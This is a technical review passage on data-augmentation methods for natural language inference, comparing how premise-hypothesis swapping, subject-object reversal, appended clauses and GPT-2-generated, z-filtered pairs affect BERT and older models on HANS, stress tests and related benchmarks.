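| Test | MultiNLI alone | With swapped copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD (hypothesis-only cues) | 72.2 | 71.7 | −0.5 |
| PI-SP (hypothesis-only cues) | 73.9 | 72.8 | −1.1 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 63.8 | 63.5 | −0.3 |
| IS-CS (single words) | 65.4 | 67.4 | +2.0 |
| LI-LI (word meaning) | 85.6 | 86.3 | +0.7 |
| LI-TS (swapped sentences) | 82.6 | 86.8 | +4.2 |
| ST (stress tests) | 63.5 | 66.5 | +3.0 |
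| Suite average | 72.4 | 73.6 | +1.2 |
| RTE | 75.4 | 73.3 | −2.1 |
| Diagnostic set | 36.2 | 35.3 | −0.9 |
| SICK | 54.2 | 54.7 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 66.1 | 66.8 | +0.7 |
| Average of four general tests | 58.0 | 57.6 | −0.4 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 83.5 | 83.7 | +0.2 |

The drops on the two hypothesis-only tests are about 16 pairs on PI-CD and four on PI-SP, so they could easily be due to chance. Still, the swap should have helped most on these tests.

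Liu and colleagues attribute the gains on the other tests to a more balanced distribution of data between premises and hypotheses. This could explain part of the rise on the stress tests, the largest from any rewrite. One of those tests appends a clause with a negation to the hypothesis, and swapping moves the negations in MultiNLI's premises into hypotheses with various labels. If swapping weakened the link between negation and contradiction, the score on that test would rise. But the published results for the swap combine all four stress tests, so they do not show whether this happened.

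The lack of progress on HANS is easier to explain, because the swap supplies few of the high-overlap non-entailments that a model needs. Swapping a typical entailment makes the longer, more detailed sentence the hypothesis, and that sentence contains words the new premise lacks. (Swapping the subject and object inside one sentence is a different rewrite, and it does produce the pairs that are needed.)

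The 2.1-point loss on RTE is the largest drop on a general test from any of the four rewrites. Most swapped entailments probably become neutral, so entailments make up a smaller share of the doubled training set, and the model may predict them too rarely. RTE tests only whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so this could lower the model's score. However, a model that predicted entailment less often should also have done better on HANS, and this one did not.

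### How much of the average comes from LI-TS

Swapping has the highest suite average of the four rewrites, in large part because of one test, LI-TS, which consists of swapped MultiNLI pairs much like the new training data. The gain on LI-TS shows that training on swapped pairs helps a model classify swapped pairs. That is a real skill, since a model that understood contradiction could do this without the extra training, but the gain is poor evidence of general robustness.

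The changes on the seven parts add up to 8.0 points, and LI-TS accounts for 4.2 of them. The average gain on the other six parts is about 0.6 points, compared with about 0.95 for back-translation, which would then rank first. Both leads are weak evidence because each method had only three training runs.

### What the labelling model may have added

The second problem is that the ensemble labelled about two-thirds of the swapped pairs. Training a small model on a larger model's answers, known as distillation, can improve the small model whatever the examples look like. The ensemble scored 82.8 on the suite average, compared with 72.4 for BERT-base. None of the other three rewrites used labels from a stronger model.

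Distillation does not explain the pattern of gains especially well. After training on the swapped pairs, BERT-base improved on the stress tests and IS-CS, where the ensemble outscored it by 9.0 and 12.5 points. But it did not improve on PI-CD or HANS, where the ensemble outscored it by even more, 12.8 and 13.7 points. Perhaps BERT-base can learn from labels on swapped pairs only what those pairs illustrate.

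Three more training runs would help separate the effects:

- MultiNLI plus plain copies of its pairs, to measure the effect of extra training.
- MultiNLI plus swapped pairs, with the non-contradictions labelled by people or by a BERT-base model that has trained only on MultiNLI. A gain over the plain copies would come from the swap.
- MultiNLI plus copies in the original order, with the ensemble's labels for the entailments and neutral pairs. A gain over the plain copies would come from the ensemble.

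Liu and colleagues ran none of these experiments. The closest substitutes are older experiments with swapped pairs, which did not use a stronger model to label the pairs.

### Origins in logical consistency

Researchers first swapped premise and hypothesis to test models. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) swapped the two sentences in each contradiction pair from SNLI's test set. The decomposable attention model (DAM), a small model from before BERT, labelled 85.94 percent of these pairs correctly in the original order and 78.13 percent in reverse. They then redesigned DAM to process the sentences in both orders and add the results before deciding whether the pair is a contradiction. This version scored 85.69 percent in the original order and 85.20 percent in reverse, though its accuracy on the whole test set fell by 0.76 points. A change in architecture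 can therefore make a model almost equally accurate on contradictions in both orders, without any new training pairs.

Minervini and Riedel wrote the symmetry of contradiction as a logical rule and counted how often three models broke it on SNLI's training pairs. When a model labelled a pair a contradiction, it gave the reversed pair a different label between 9.84 and 46.17 percent of the time. Under two further rules, a pair labelled entailment or neutral must not become a contradiction when swapped.

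They then added a penalty to the training loss. For the symmetry rule it is

max(0, p(contradiction | s₁, s₂) − p(contradiction | s₂, s₁))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sentences and p is the model's probability. If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the penalty is 0.6. During training, a program edits sentences to make the penalty as large as possible, and a language model rules out edits that do not read like plausible English. The penalty needs no labels, because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

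To test the result, Minervini and Riedel took the 100 SNLI test pairs on which DAM was most inconsistent and added their reversals, which they labelled by hand. DAM's accuracy rose from 47.40 to 83.33 percent. It started low partly because they had chosen the pairs for its failures, but ESIM, another of the three models, also improved on the same pairs, from 72.40 to 89.06 percent. DAM's accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, rising from 86.29 to 86.43 percent on SNLI and from 73.28 to 73.51 percent on MultiNLI.

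Wang and colleagues were the first of these groups to use the swap to test whether models rely on annotation cues. They reasoned that swapping the test pairs changes which words appear in the hypothesis, so a model that depends on those words should do worse. A model that relies on the meaning of the sentences should stay accurate on contradictions but lose accuracy on entailments if the swapped pairs are still labeled "entailment". ESIM's accuracy on contradictions fell from 86.1 to 70.1 percent. The accuracy of KIM, a version of ESIM with access to word relations such as synonyms and antonyms, fell only from 84.5 to 79.6 percent.

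The model trained with the logical penalty fell from 75.1 to 64.6 percent on contradictions. Its score on entailments stayed at about 86 percent, which means it usually answered "entailment" in both directions. The rules for swapped pairs allow this, since they only forbid an entailment from turning into a contradiction.

Wang and colleagues also assume that neutral pairs stay neutral. They acknowledge the problem with the example about books, but argue that it is rare because most of the models lost about as much accuracy on neutral pairs as on contradictions. This argument is weak because it uses the models' answers to validate the labels meant to test those models.

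### Training on swapped pairs without a stronger model

Wang and colleagues went on to train five models on MultiNLI after swapping a random share of its contradictions and neutral pairs. They kept the original labels, so no stronger model was involved. These are the scores on the negation stress test, in the matched genres:

| Model | None swapped | Half swapped | All swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
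| InferSent | 48.78 | 49.65 | 50.24 |
| DGA | 44.91 | 44.02 | 40.18 |
| ESIM | 45.16 | 44.67 | 43.01 |
| KIM | 51.38 | 40.91 | 38.86 |
| Model with the logical penalty | 40.18 | 37.38 | 34.19 |

Only InferSent improved, and by less than two points. On the word-overlap stress test, ESIM fell from 57.41 to 37.73 percent, not far above random guessing. If swapping alone weakened the negation cue, more of these scores should have risen.

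The experiment is a poor match for the 2020 recipe, though. It replaced every contradiction and neutral pair with its swapped version and left the entailments in their original order. A short premise with a long hypothesis was then almost never an entailment, so sentence order became a new shortcut. That shortcut fails on the stress tests, where the sentences are in their usual order.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, ran a cleaner experiment with BERT-base. They trained it on SNLI and MultiNLI, then trained it again with an additional penalty for each pair and its swapped copy:

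|log c(P, H) − log c(H, P)|

Here c is the probability of contradiction, P is the premise and H is the hypothesis. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a penalty of about 1.1. If both probabilities are 0.3, the penalty is zero, even if the pair is a contradiction. The swapped copies have no labels of their own.

The test used 100,000 pairs of randomly chosen photo captions on the same topic. Among the pairs that the model classified as a contradiction in at least one order, the share classified differently in the other order fell from 59.7 to 28.1 percent with the penalty. The comparison model was also trained twice, so the extra training does not explain the drop. With only 1 percent of the labelled data, the penalty still reduced the share to 39.2 percent, so models seem to learn little about symmetry from ordinary labels.

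Minervini and Riedel counted only pairs that the model called a contradiction in a given order, so their violation rates are not directly comparable with the 59.7 percent. By their measure, the predictions that Li and colleagues published for one BERT-base run give about 43 percent, which is still high for a model much stronger than DAM. Random caption pairs are probably harder to judge consistently than pairs that someone wrote to fit a label.

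This experiment suggests that BERT-base could have achieved much of its gain on LI-TS without the ensemble. Accuracy on MultiNLI went from 84.0 to 84.1 percent, so the experiment gives no reason to expect gains elsewhere. Li and colleagues did not evaluate on HANS or run a hypothesis-only test.

They also tried adding unlabelled caption pairs and a second penalty for breaking rules that link three sentences. The share of all test pairs with inconsistent answers then fell from 19.3 to 1.1 percent, but much of this drop came from the model predicting fewer contradictions. In the published run, the number of pairs it called a contradiction in at least one order fell from 26,803 to 5,327. Neutral may often be the right answer for random captions, but a model can also avoid breaking a rule about contradiction by rarely predicting contradiction.

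### Swap consistency in later models

More data and larger models have not reliably fixed the problem. In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020), models misclassified reversed pairs that they had labelled correctly in the original order, and training on about nine times as much data helped little. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021), larger versions of pretrained models were more accurate than smaller ones on every task, but some were less consistent when the sentences were swapped.

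*Striking a Balance* (2022) returned to penalties during training, for tasks such as paraphrase detection where the order of the two sentences should never affect the answer. Its penalty compares the model's probabilities for all labels in the two orders. This would be wrong for NLI, where swapping an entailment pair should often change its label, so an NLI penalty can compare only the probability of contradiction.

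Large language models also break the symmetry of contradiction. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on sentences from mathematical writing, and 49 of 495 contradictions got different labels in the two orders. Even the rule that every sentence entails itself failed for 3 of 2,312 sentences. The paper points out that the people who labelled SICK, one of the general tests in the 2020 experiment, did not always label symmetrically either. The models in the study, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, are old by 2026 standards. The study also found them less prone than earlier models to answering from the hypothesis alone, so a model can rely less on that shortcut and still treat contradiction as if the order mattered.

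## Rules written for one named shortcut

The four general rewrites produce few pairs that have high word overlap but are not entailments. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, wrote a rule that creates such pairs by reversing the subject and object of a sentence. A few hundred of them changed BERT's answers on several sentence types that the rule never produces. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tried a rule to counter negation words and similar cues, but it helped little on examples worded differently from its own.

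### Reversing subject and object

Min and colleagues' program searches MultiNLI for sentences with a subject, a verb and one object, using the grammatical analyses that come with the dataset. It skips the telephone conversations, which are noisier, and any sentence whose subject or object is a personal pronoun or whose main verb is "be" or "have". It then swaps the subject and object, keeps the tense and corrects the verb ending. For example, "The movie stars Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise" becomes "Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise star the movie."

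A reversed sentence can be used to build a new pair in two ways. For example, the MultiNLI premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" entails "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos." The first method keeps the premise and pairs it with the reversed hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." The second method discards the premise and pairs the original hypothesis with its reversal, so the two sentences have the same words apart from the verb ending. Both methods label the new pair neutral. The second needs only ordinary sentences, so it would work on any text.

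Swapping subject and object produces crude sentences, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage" from "The carriage made a lot of noise". Some labels are also wrong, because the swapped sentence can still follow from the original. If the buyer met the seller, for example, the seller also met the buyer. Min and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs. The largest was all that the first method could extract from MultiNLI, about 0.3 percent of the training set. They added each set to MultiNLI separately and trained BERT-base five times, or 15 times for the most successful method. The baseline is the average of 100 runs on MultiNLI alone.

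### Two explanations for BERT's failure

Min and colleagues considered two explanations for why BERT does so badly on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that pretraining gives BERT too little information about grammar. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT has this information but does not use it for NLI, because MultiNLI has too few examples in which grammar determines the label. McCoy and colleagues had leaned towards the second explanation, since BERT-base does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require a model to tell a subject from an object.

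If the grammar is missing, BERT has to learn each construction from scratch, which should take many examples and help only with that construction. If only the connection is missing, a few examples of one construction should be enough and should also improve performance on others.

### Which rewrites worked

The table gives accuracy on the overlap examples in HANS whose correct label is non-entailment. BERT trained on MultiNLI alone gets 28 percent right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

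| Added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with its own reversal | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Original premise with reversed hypothesis | 7% | 40% | 44% |
| Sentence with passive versions, right and wrong | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| Sentence with wrong passive versions only | 36% | 45% | 39% |
| Mixture of reversals and passives | 32% | 64% | 71% |
| Randomly shuffled words, random label | 26% | 19% | 35% |

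Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at about 84 percent with every set. Pairing a sentence with its own reversal worked best, and 405 pairs produced almost all of the gain. Pairing the reversed hypothesis with the original premise worked less well, probably because the hypothesis often contains words that the premise lacks. In the El Grecos example, the premise lacks "contain", so the pair is weaker evidence against the shortcut.

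The shuffled pairs were a control. If any scrambled text could teach BERT that word order matters, they should have helped too, but they produced no reliable gain.

In the passive pairs, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" entails "16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection", but not "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos." The wrong passives are also non-entailments with high word overlap, yet they helped much less than the reversals. Min and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to pay attention to word order only when the word "by" is present.

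### What carried over to other sentences

All the added pairs in the best set have the same construction. Performance improved greatly on four of the five overlap constructions in HANS with the answer "non-entailment".

| Premise | Hypothesis | MultiNLI alone | With 405 pairs | With 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 19% | 100% | 100% |
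| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 41% | 81% | 89% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 33% | 77% | 83% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 45% | 69% | 81% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 1% | 29% | 13% |

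The first row uses the same construction as the added pairs, with different vocabulary. The next three rows, with a prepositional phrase, a relative clause and a conjunction respectively, are evidence for the Missed Connection Hypothesis. Many reversed sentences are absurd, so a model could learn simply to reject implausible hypotheses. That can't explain the results on HANS, because McCoy and colleagues chose its vocabulary so that all its sentences are plausible.

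The gains came at a cost on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. These are the results for the 1,215 pairs on all three parts of HANS:

| Part of HANS | Entailment: before | After | Non-entailment: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused words | 96% | 77% | 28% | 73% |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 99% | 85% | 5% | 23% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 99% | 97% | 13% | 18% |

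In the first part, BERT answered "entailment" less often after the rewrites and also got better at telling entailments from non-entailments. Before the rewrites, it answered "entailment" for 96 percent of the entailments and 72 percent of the non-entailments, a gap of 24 points. Afterwards the figures were 77 and 27 percent, a gap of 50 points. In the second part, the gap grew only from 4 to 8 points, so most of the improvement on non-entailments came from answering "entailment" less often in general.

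In the second part, the exception was pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2 to 50 percent. Min and colleagues think further progress there may require adding pairs in which the hypothesis consists of consecutive words from the premise.

The overall HANS score rose only from 57 to 62 percent. The mixture of reversals and passives reached 65 percent with 405 pairs because it lost less on the entailments. Min and colleagues still call reversal alone the more effective method, and it is more effective on the overlap non-entailments, which were their target.

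### Grammar or word order?

Min and colleagues conclude that the reversed pairs made BERT use abstract knowledge of grammar that it already had. They treat the passives as an exception, for which pretraining may not have given BERT strong enough representations and many more examples would be needed.

A simpler rule, answering "non-entailment" if the hypothesis puts the shared words in a different order, could also explain many of these results. In the table of five constructions, the first four hypotheses change the order of the premise's nouns and verbs. The passive example keeps "senators", "helped" and "managers" in the same order. The second and third parts of HANS also keep the order, and BERT improved little on them.

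The valid passives support the same conclusion. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", which reverses the order of the nouns. After training with the 1,215 pairs, BERT's accuracy on these valid inferences fell from 100 to 67 percent. It answered "entailment" for 87 percent of the invalid passive inferences, so it accepted invalid inferences more often than valid ones. A model that ignored the grammar would have done better, because it would have accepted both equally often.

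The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not predict the improvement on "The managers heard the secretary", where the word order stays the same. Accuracy also fell somewhat on entailments that keep the order, such as "The tourists by the actor called the authors" and "The tourists called the authors". But BERT may have learned a mixture of grammar and word order, and the HANS scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

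### Training on HANS's own templates

A year earlier, McCoy and colleagues had tried the most direct approach, training on examples like those in the test. They generated 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates as HANS, excluding any that appeared in HANS itself, and added them to MultiNLI. BERT then scored close to 100 percent on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on the MultiNLI test set rose from 84.1 to 84.4 percent.

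BERT could have succeeded by memorising the templates. To test this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time withholding six templates from training and testing on them. When the subject-object template was withheld, BERT still classified all of its test pairs correctly, compared with none after training on MultiNLI alone. On the pairs with prepositional phrases, accuracy rose from 25 to 97 percent.

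On other templates, BERT replaced one shortcut with another. When the training set included invalid passive inferences but no valid ones, accuracy on the valid ones fell from 100 percent to zero. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned to treat every passive premise as a non-entailment. When the training set included only the valid ones, BERT got none of the invalid ones right. Much the same happened with clauses after "because" and "unless". "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails "The banker ran", but it would not if the first word were "unless". When McCoy and colleagues withheld both kinds from training, BERT was right on all the non-entailments and only 3 percent of the entailments, so it answered "non-entailment" almost every time, whatever the first word was.

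McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from an outside dataset, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the reverse. Adding the HANS-like pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the non-entailments from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. (The first two figures match those for the reversed pairs by coincidence.) They suspect that sentence length explains the gap, because most HANS sentences are short. The reversed pairs reduce this risk because they come from real sentences that vary in length and vocabulary.

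### The same reversal in a model without pretraining

Reversal did not generalize in an earlier model. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (Nie, Wang and Bansal, 2018) reversed subjects and objects in SNLI premises and labeled the new pairs contradictions. In a sample of 100, human annotators chose contradiction for 84 percent and neutral for 14 percent, so the neutral label that Min and colleagues used may often be too weak. This does not affect HANS, which counts both labels as non-entailment.

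Nie and colleagues added 20,000 such pairs in each pass through the training data of ESIM, a recurrent model without BERT's pretraining. Its accuracy on reversed test sentences rose from 2.1 to 99.1 percent. They also tested it on pairs in which an adjective moves from one noun to another. For example, the premise "A young man is talking to a woman" and the hypothesis "A man is talking to a young woman" form a neutral pair. Accuracy on these pairs rose only from 4.8 to 6.5 percent, while the share of wrong "contradiction" answers rose from 9.6 to 26.9 percent.

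Training on the moved adjectives did not teach ESIM to handle reversed sentences either. It scored 99.6 percent on moved adjectives but only 1.0 percent on reversed sentences, where it now answered "neutral" about a quarter of the time.

This fits the idea that BERT's pretraining supplied grammatical information that a few reversed pairs could activate. But the comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different data and very different numbers of added pairs. Moving an adjective also resembles reversal less than the HANS constructions do, and Min and colleagues did not test moved adjectives.

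### Writing out who did what

If BERT fails to use its grammatical information, another option is to label the relevant parts of the sentence. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, without adding any pairs or targeting a specific shortcut. A separate program identifies up to three verbs in each training sentence, along with who or what performs each action and who or what it affects, and appends them to the sentence. The test sentences are left unchanged. After "Someone takes the drink, then holds it", the program adds "takes", "Someone" and "the drink", then "holds", "Someone" and "it", with special markers to label each part.

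Averaged over five runs, BERT-base improved on every test, mostly by a little.

| Test | MultiNLI alone | With the structures |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| HANS, reused words | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| HANS, unbroken stretch | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| HANS, grammatical unit | 56.0 | 58.3 |
| MultiNLI hard pairs (hypothesis-only cues) | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Stress test, negation | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| Stress test, word overlap | 59.5 | 60.2 |
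| Stress test, length mismatch | 81.3 | 81.5 |

The largest gain, 6.9 points on the first part of HANS, is also one of the least certain. The standard deviation between runs was 7.8 points before the change and 5.6 after it, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points. RoBERTa-base, which started with better scores, did not improve on any of the eight tests. XLNet, another pretrained model, improved on the HANS and stress tests but did slightly worse on MultiNLI and its hard pairs.

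SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset in which a model picks the most plausible next event. A classifier that uses only word overlap does about as well on it as guessing. Moosavi and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each question with a reversed copy of the premise, so "Someone holds up a key" became "a key holds up someone". BERT answered 27.7 percent of the altered questions correctly, compared with 81.1 percent of the ordinary ones. With the added structures, its score rose to 47.1 percent on the altered questions but fell to 79.1 percent on the ordinary ones.

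A model can favour overlapping text even when its training data do not reward this, perhaps because of its pretraining. Removing the imbalance from MultiNLI might therefore not remove all of the shortcut.

### Appending a clause that changes nothing

Zhou and Bansal worked on two cues in MultiNLI. One was high word overlap, and the other was five words that people often use when writing a contradiction: "not", "no", "any", "never" and "anything". For each word, they appended a clause containing it to hypotheses and kept the label. The clause for "not" is "and false is not true", and the one for "any" is "and any true is true". They appended "and true is true" to counter the overlap shortcut. These clauses come from, or imitate, the stress tests of Naik and colleagues.

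They measured success on a stress test that has the same clauses and on a set of naturally worded MultiNLI pairs, chosen so that the cue points to the correct label half the time. For the contradiction words, this set has 1,100 pairs with one of the five words in the hypothesis and no negation in the premise. The 550 pairs that are not contradictions are the hard half.

Zhou and Bansal's main model was a recurrent network that had no BERT-style pretraining and read the two sentences separately. They also tested BERT-base. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on the hard part of each test, where the cue gives the wrong answer. The last column shows results for their second method, which repeats counterexamples already in MultiNLI.

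| Model and cue | Hard part of | MultiNLI alone | 500 with clause | 50,000 with clause | 50,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, contradiction words | Stress test | 38.7 | 65.8 | 68.4 | 42.1 |
| Recurrent, contradiction words | Natural pairs | 45.7 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| Recurrent, word overlap | Stress test | 37.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 | 29.5 |
| Recurrent, word overlap | Natural pairs | 59.4 | 61.3 | 58.6 | 64.7 |
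| BERT, contradiction words | Stress test | 41.9 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 43.2 |
| BERT, contradiction words | Natural pairs | 71.2 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 70.2 |
| BERT, word overlap | Stress test | 6.5 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 5.9 |
| BERT, word overlap | Natural pairs | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

With 500 added pairs, the recurrent model gained 27 points on the stress test for contradiction words and nothing on the natural pairs. With 50,000 added pairs, its score on the natural pairs rose by 1.4 points to 47.1. That gain could easily be chance, since the baseline's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. BERT showed the same pattern, so the lack of transfer is not just a weakness of an older model.

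There was less reason to expect transfer for word overlap, because the stress test and the hard natural pairs cover opposite sides of the shortcut. The contradiction words are a fairer test, because in both the stress test and the natural pairs, the examples contain "not" but the correct answer isn't "contradiction".

### Learning the wording of the rule

A model can fit the new pairs most simply by learning to ignore "and false is not true". This helps with sentences that contain the clause, but it doesn't help when "not" is part of a hypothesis's meaning, because the model then has to compare the hypothesis with the premise. Zhou and Bansal conclude that the rules for these clauses are too simple, though they think more natural and varied sentences might work.

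Counting labels would overstate progress. Suppose "not" occurs in 10,000 hypotheses and half of them are contradictions. Adding 10,000 pairs with the clause, a third of them contradictions, lowers the share of contradictions to about 42 percent and the z-statistic from 35 to 25. The cue looks weaker in the dataset as a whole, but it is as reliable as before in sentences without the clause, and the clause is easy to recognise.

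The results also cast doubt on what the stress test measures. BERT originally got only 6.5 percent of entailed pairs right when "and true is true" followed the hypothesis. After training on 500 examples with the clause, it got 82.4 percent right, and its score on natural pairs stayed the same. Much of the original weakness probably came from unfamiliarity with the clause, which never appears in MultiNLI.

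### Repeating counterexamples

MultiNLI already has natural counterexamples to both cues, and Zhou and Bansal tried giving them more weight by repeating them. For the contradiction words, they selected pairs that are not contradictions but have one of these words in the hypothesis and not in the premise. For overlap, they selected the non-entailment pairs whose two sentences share the most words. They added between 500 and 50,000 copies of these pairs.

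For contradiction words, the recurrent model's score on the natural hard pairs peaked at 49.0 with 20,000 copies, 3.3 points above the baseline, and fell to 47.9 with 50,000. Repetition worked somewhat better for overlap, raising the score from 59.4 to 64.7. BERT gained nothing for contradiction words and at most about a point for overlap, a gain that could be due to chance.

Repetition avoids the artificial wording, and its labels are as good as those in MultiNLI. But the copies contain no new sentences, so a model can memorise them. Zhou and Bansal found that the last 30,000 copies made little difference, and a large gap remained between the hard pairs and the full set.

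### Why one rule transfers and the other barely does

Both rules add counterexamples to a shortcut, but a model can fit them in different ways. The appended clauses are a few fixed strings, so the model can learn them as a special case. The reversed sentences vary in vocabulary and have no common marker like "by". To fit them, BERT has to use word order or grammatical roles, which also matter in other sentences.

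How easily a model can detect the better feature matters too. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) studies this with a small recurrent network that sorts sequences of ten numbers into two classes. A "strong" feature, such as two identical neighbours, always determines the class. In the initial 200,000 training examples, a "weak" feature, the number 2, appears exactly when the strong one does, so the network can get every example right by looking for a 2. Jha and colleagues then added counterexamples, up to 100,000 sequences with only the weak feature and up to 100,000 with only the strong one.

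The counterexamples were sequences that contained the weak feature (the number 2) without the strong one. When the strong feature was easy to detect (the number 1 anywhere in the sequence), the network learned to use it even with only one counterexample for every 10,000 sequences containing both features. When the strong feature was hard to detect (two identical numbers side by side), the network stopped relying on the number 2 but often did not learn to use the strong feature instead, even with as many counterexamples as ordinary sequences. It learned to use the strong feature only when there were also many sequences containing that feature alone.

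In NLI, the reversed pairs are weak-only counterexamples because they have high overlap without entailment. If pretraining makes subjects and objects easy for BERT to detect, a few hundred pairs may be enough, which would also help explain why ESIM failed to transfer. Passives would be harder to detect. Jha and colleagues caution that their task is simple and that large pretrained models may behave differently.

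They also found that small numbers of counterexamples, up to about 1 percent of the training data, often made the network switch from relying on one weak feature to relying on another. The reversed pairs make up well under 1 percent of the training data, and the results on passives are consistent with such a switch. If the network did switch, testing only the targeted kind of example would overstate the benefit, as it did for the appended clauses.

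The results differ partly because the tests did. Min and colleagues measured transfer on HANS, where the answers to short sentences about senators and artists also depend on who did what. Zhou and Bansal measured it on ordinary MultiNLI sentences. None of these experiments tested whether the reversed pairs help on naturally worded examples with high overlap, and BERT already got 87 percent of the hard ones right without them. Many of those hard examples may have a negation in only one sentence, which would let a model answer correctly through a different shortcut.

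### The cue must be known beforehand

Zhou and Bansal object to all such rules because someone has to know the cue before writing the rule. Balancing "not" does nothing about "also", which tends to signal a neutral pair, and there are too many such words to handle one at a time. PDD later automated the search for individual words, but people still had to choose the kinds of feature. The objection also applies to subject-object reversal, since researchers needed HANS to discover that problem.

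Their alternative changes the model. They first tried to remove information about the labels from the vectors for individual words, but this helped little with contradiction words and made the overlap results worse. They then trained a second, simpler model that ignores word order, and projected the main model's output onto the space orthogonal to the second model's output to remove whatever the second model could predict.

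With this method, the recurrent model's accuracy on the hard natural pairs rose from 45.7 to 56.3 percent for contradiction words and from 59.4 to 69.3 percent for overlap. Both gains are much larger than those from adding data, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 1.4 points. Combining the method with the added data brought no further improvement. Zhou and Bansal did not try it on BERT, because it suits models that encode the two sentences separately. The method also assumes that the shortcuts lie in word choice, but it doesn't require a list of the words.

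## Generating new training pairs to cover several shortcuts

A program that writes new pairs can produce far more than needed and discard those that fit a known shortcut. Wu and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-2, an early text generator, and tested the result on the same seven-part suite as the four simple rewrites. Their best version raised BERT-base's average by 4.2 points, while swapping the premise and hypothesis raised it by 1.2.

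### Training GPT-2 to write pairs

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on an NLI dataset to produce a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis to match. The label was often wrong, so they added a penalty for writing the same hypothesis under a different label. For each word of a training hypothesis, the penalty is

−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives that word when the label has been changed to a wrong one. A p of 0.9 costs 2.3 and a p of 0.1 costs only 0.1, so a model that ignores the label does badly.

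This was not enough to make the labels reliable. Each new pair is therefore kept only if a RoBERTa-large model trained on the original dataset gives the intended label a probability above 95 percent. BERT-base scored 88.6 percent on SNLI after training on 549,000 generated pairs that had passed this check, and 75.4 percent after training on the same number of unchecked pairs.

Some of the pairs that survive are useful counterexamples. In one, the premise is that Hatfield never warns readers in his book that he has altered details, and the hypothesis begins "Hatfield didn't inform the readers". The hypothesis has a negation, but the label is entailment. Other pairs are gibberish, such as one whose hypothesis begins "There aren, always hasn't usually been oancy situation".

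### Filtering by z-statistic

The next step, z-filtering, rejects pairs that strengthen a link between a label and any of these features:

- single words and pairs of adjacent words, counted separately for the premise and the hypothesis
- the length of the hypothesis, and its length relative to the premise
- the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise
- the label that a hypothesis-only BERT model predicts
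- a dummy feature that every pair has, which stops any label from becoming too common

The filter processes the pairs in batches. Before each batch, it computes every feature's z-statistic among the pairs kept so far and lists the 20 features with the highest z for each label. It then rejects any new pair that has a feature on the list for its own label. For example, if "nobody" is on the contradiction list, the filter rejects new contradictions with "nobody" but can still accept entailments with it. As those entailments accumulate, the word's z for contradiction falls, and the word eventually drops off the list.

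The filter rejected about 85 percent of the pairs that GPT-2 generated after training on SNLI without any guidance about shortcuts. Plain generation therefore copies the shortcuts, and Wu and colleagues warn that adding the unfiltered pairs to SNLI would strengthen them. But the filter also rejected 77 percent of SNLI's own human-written pairs, keeping 127,000 of 549,000, so the generator may have exaggerated the shortcuts only slightly.

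To have the filter reject fewer generated pairs, Wu and colleagues ran it on SNLI and trained the generator again on the result. The generator learned to imitate the pairs that passed and was penalized for the words that had made the others fail. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, the filter then rejected about 60 percent of the new pairs.

Original and generated pairs can be combined in several ways. Z-Aug keeps the whole original dataset and adds only generated pairs that do not reinforce its shortcuts. Seq-Z filters the original dataset first, then adds generated pairs to what is left. For SNLI, Seq-Z produced a dataset of about 928,000 pairs, about 86 percent of them written by GPT-2.

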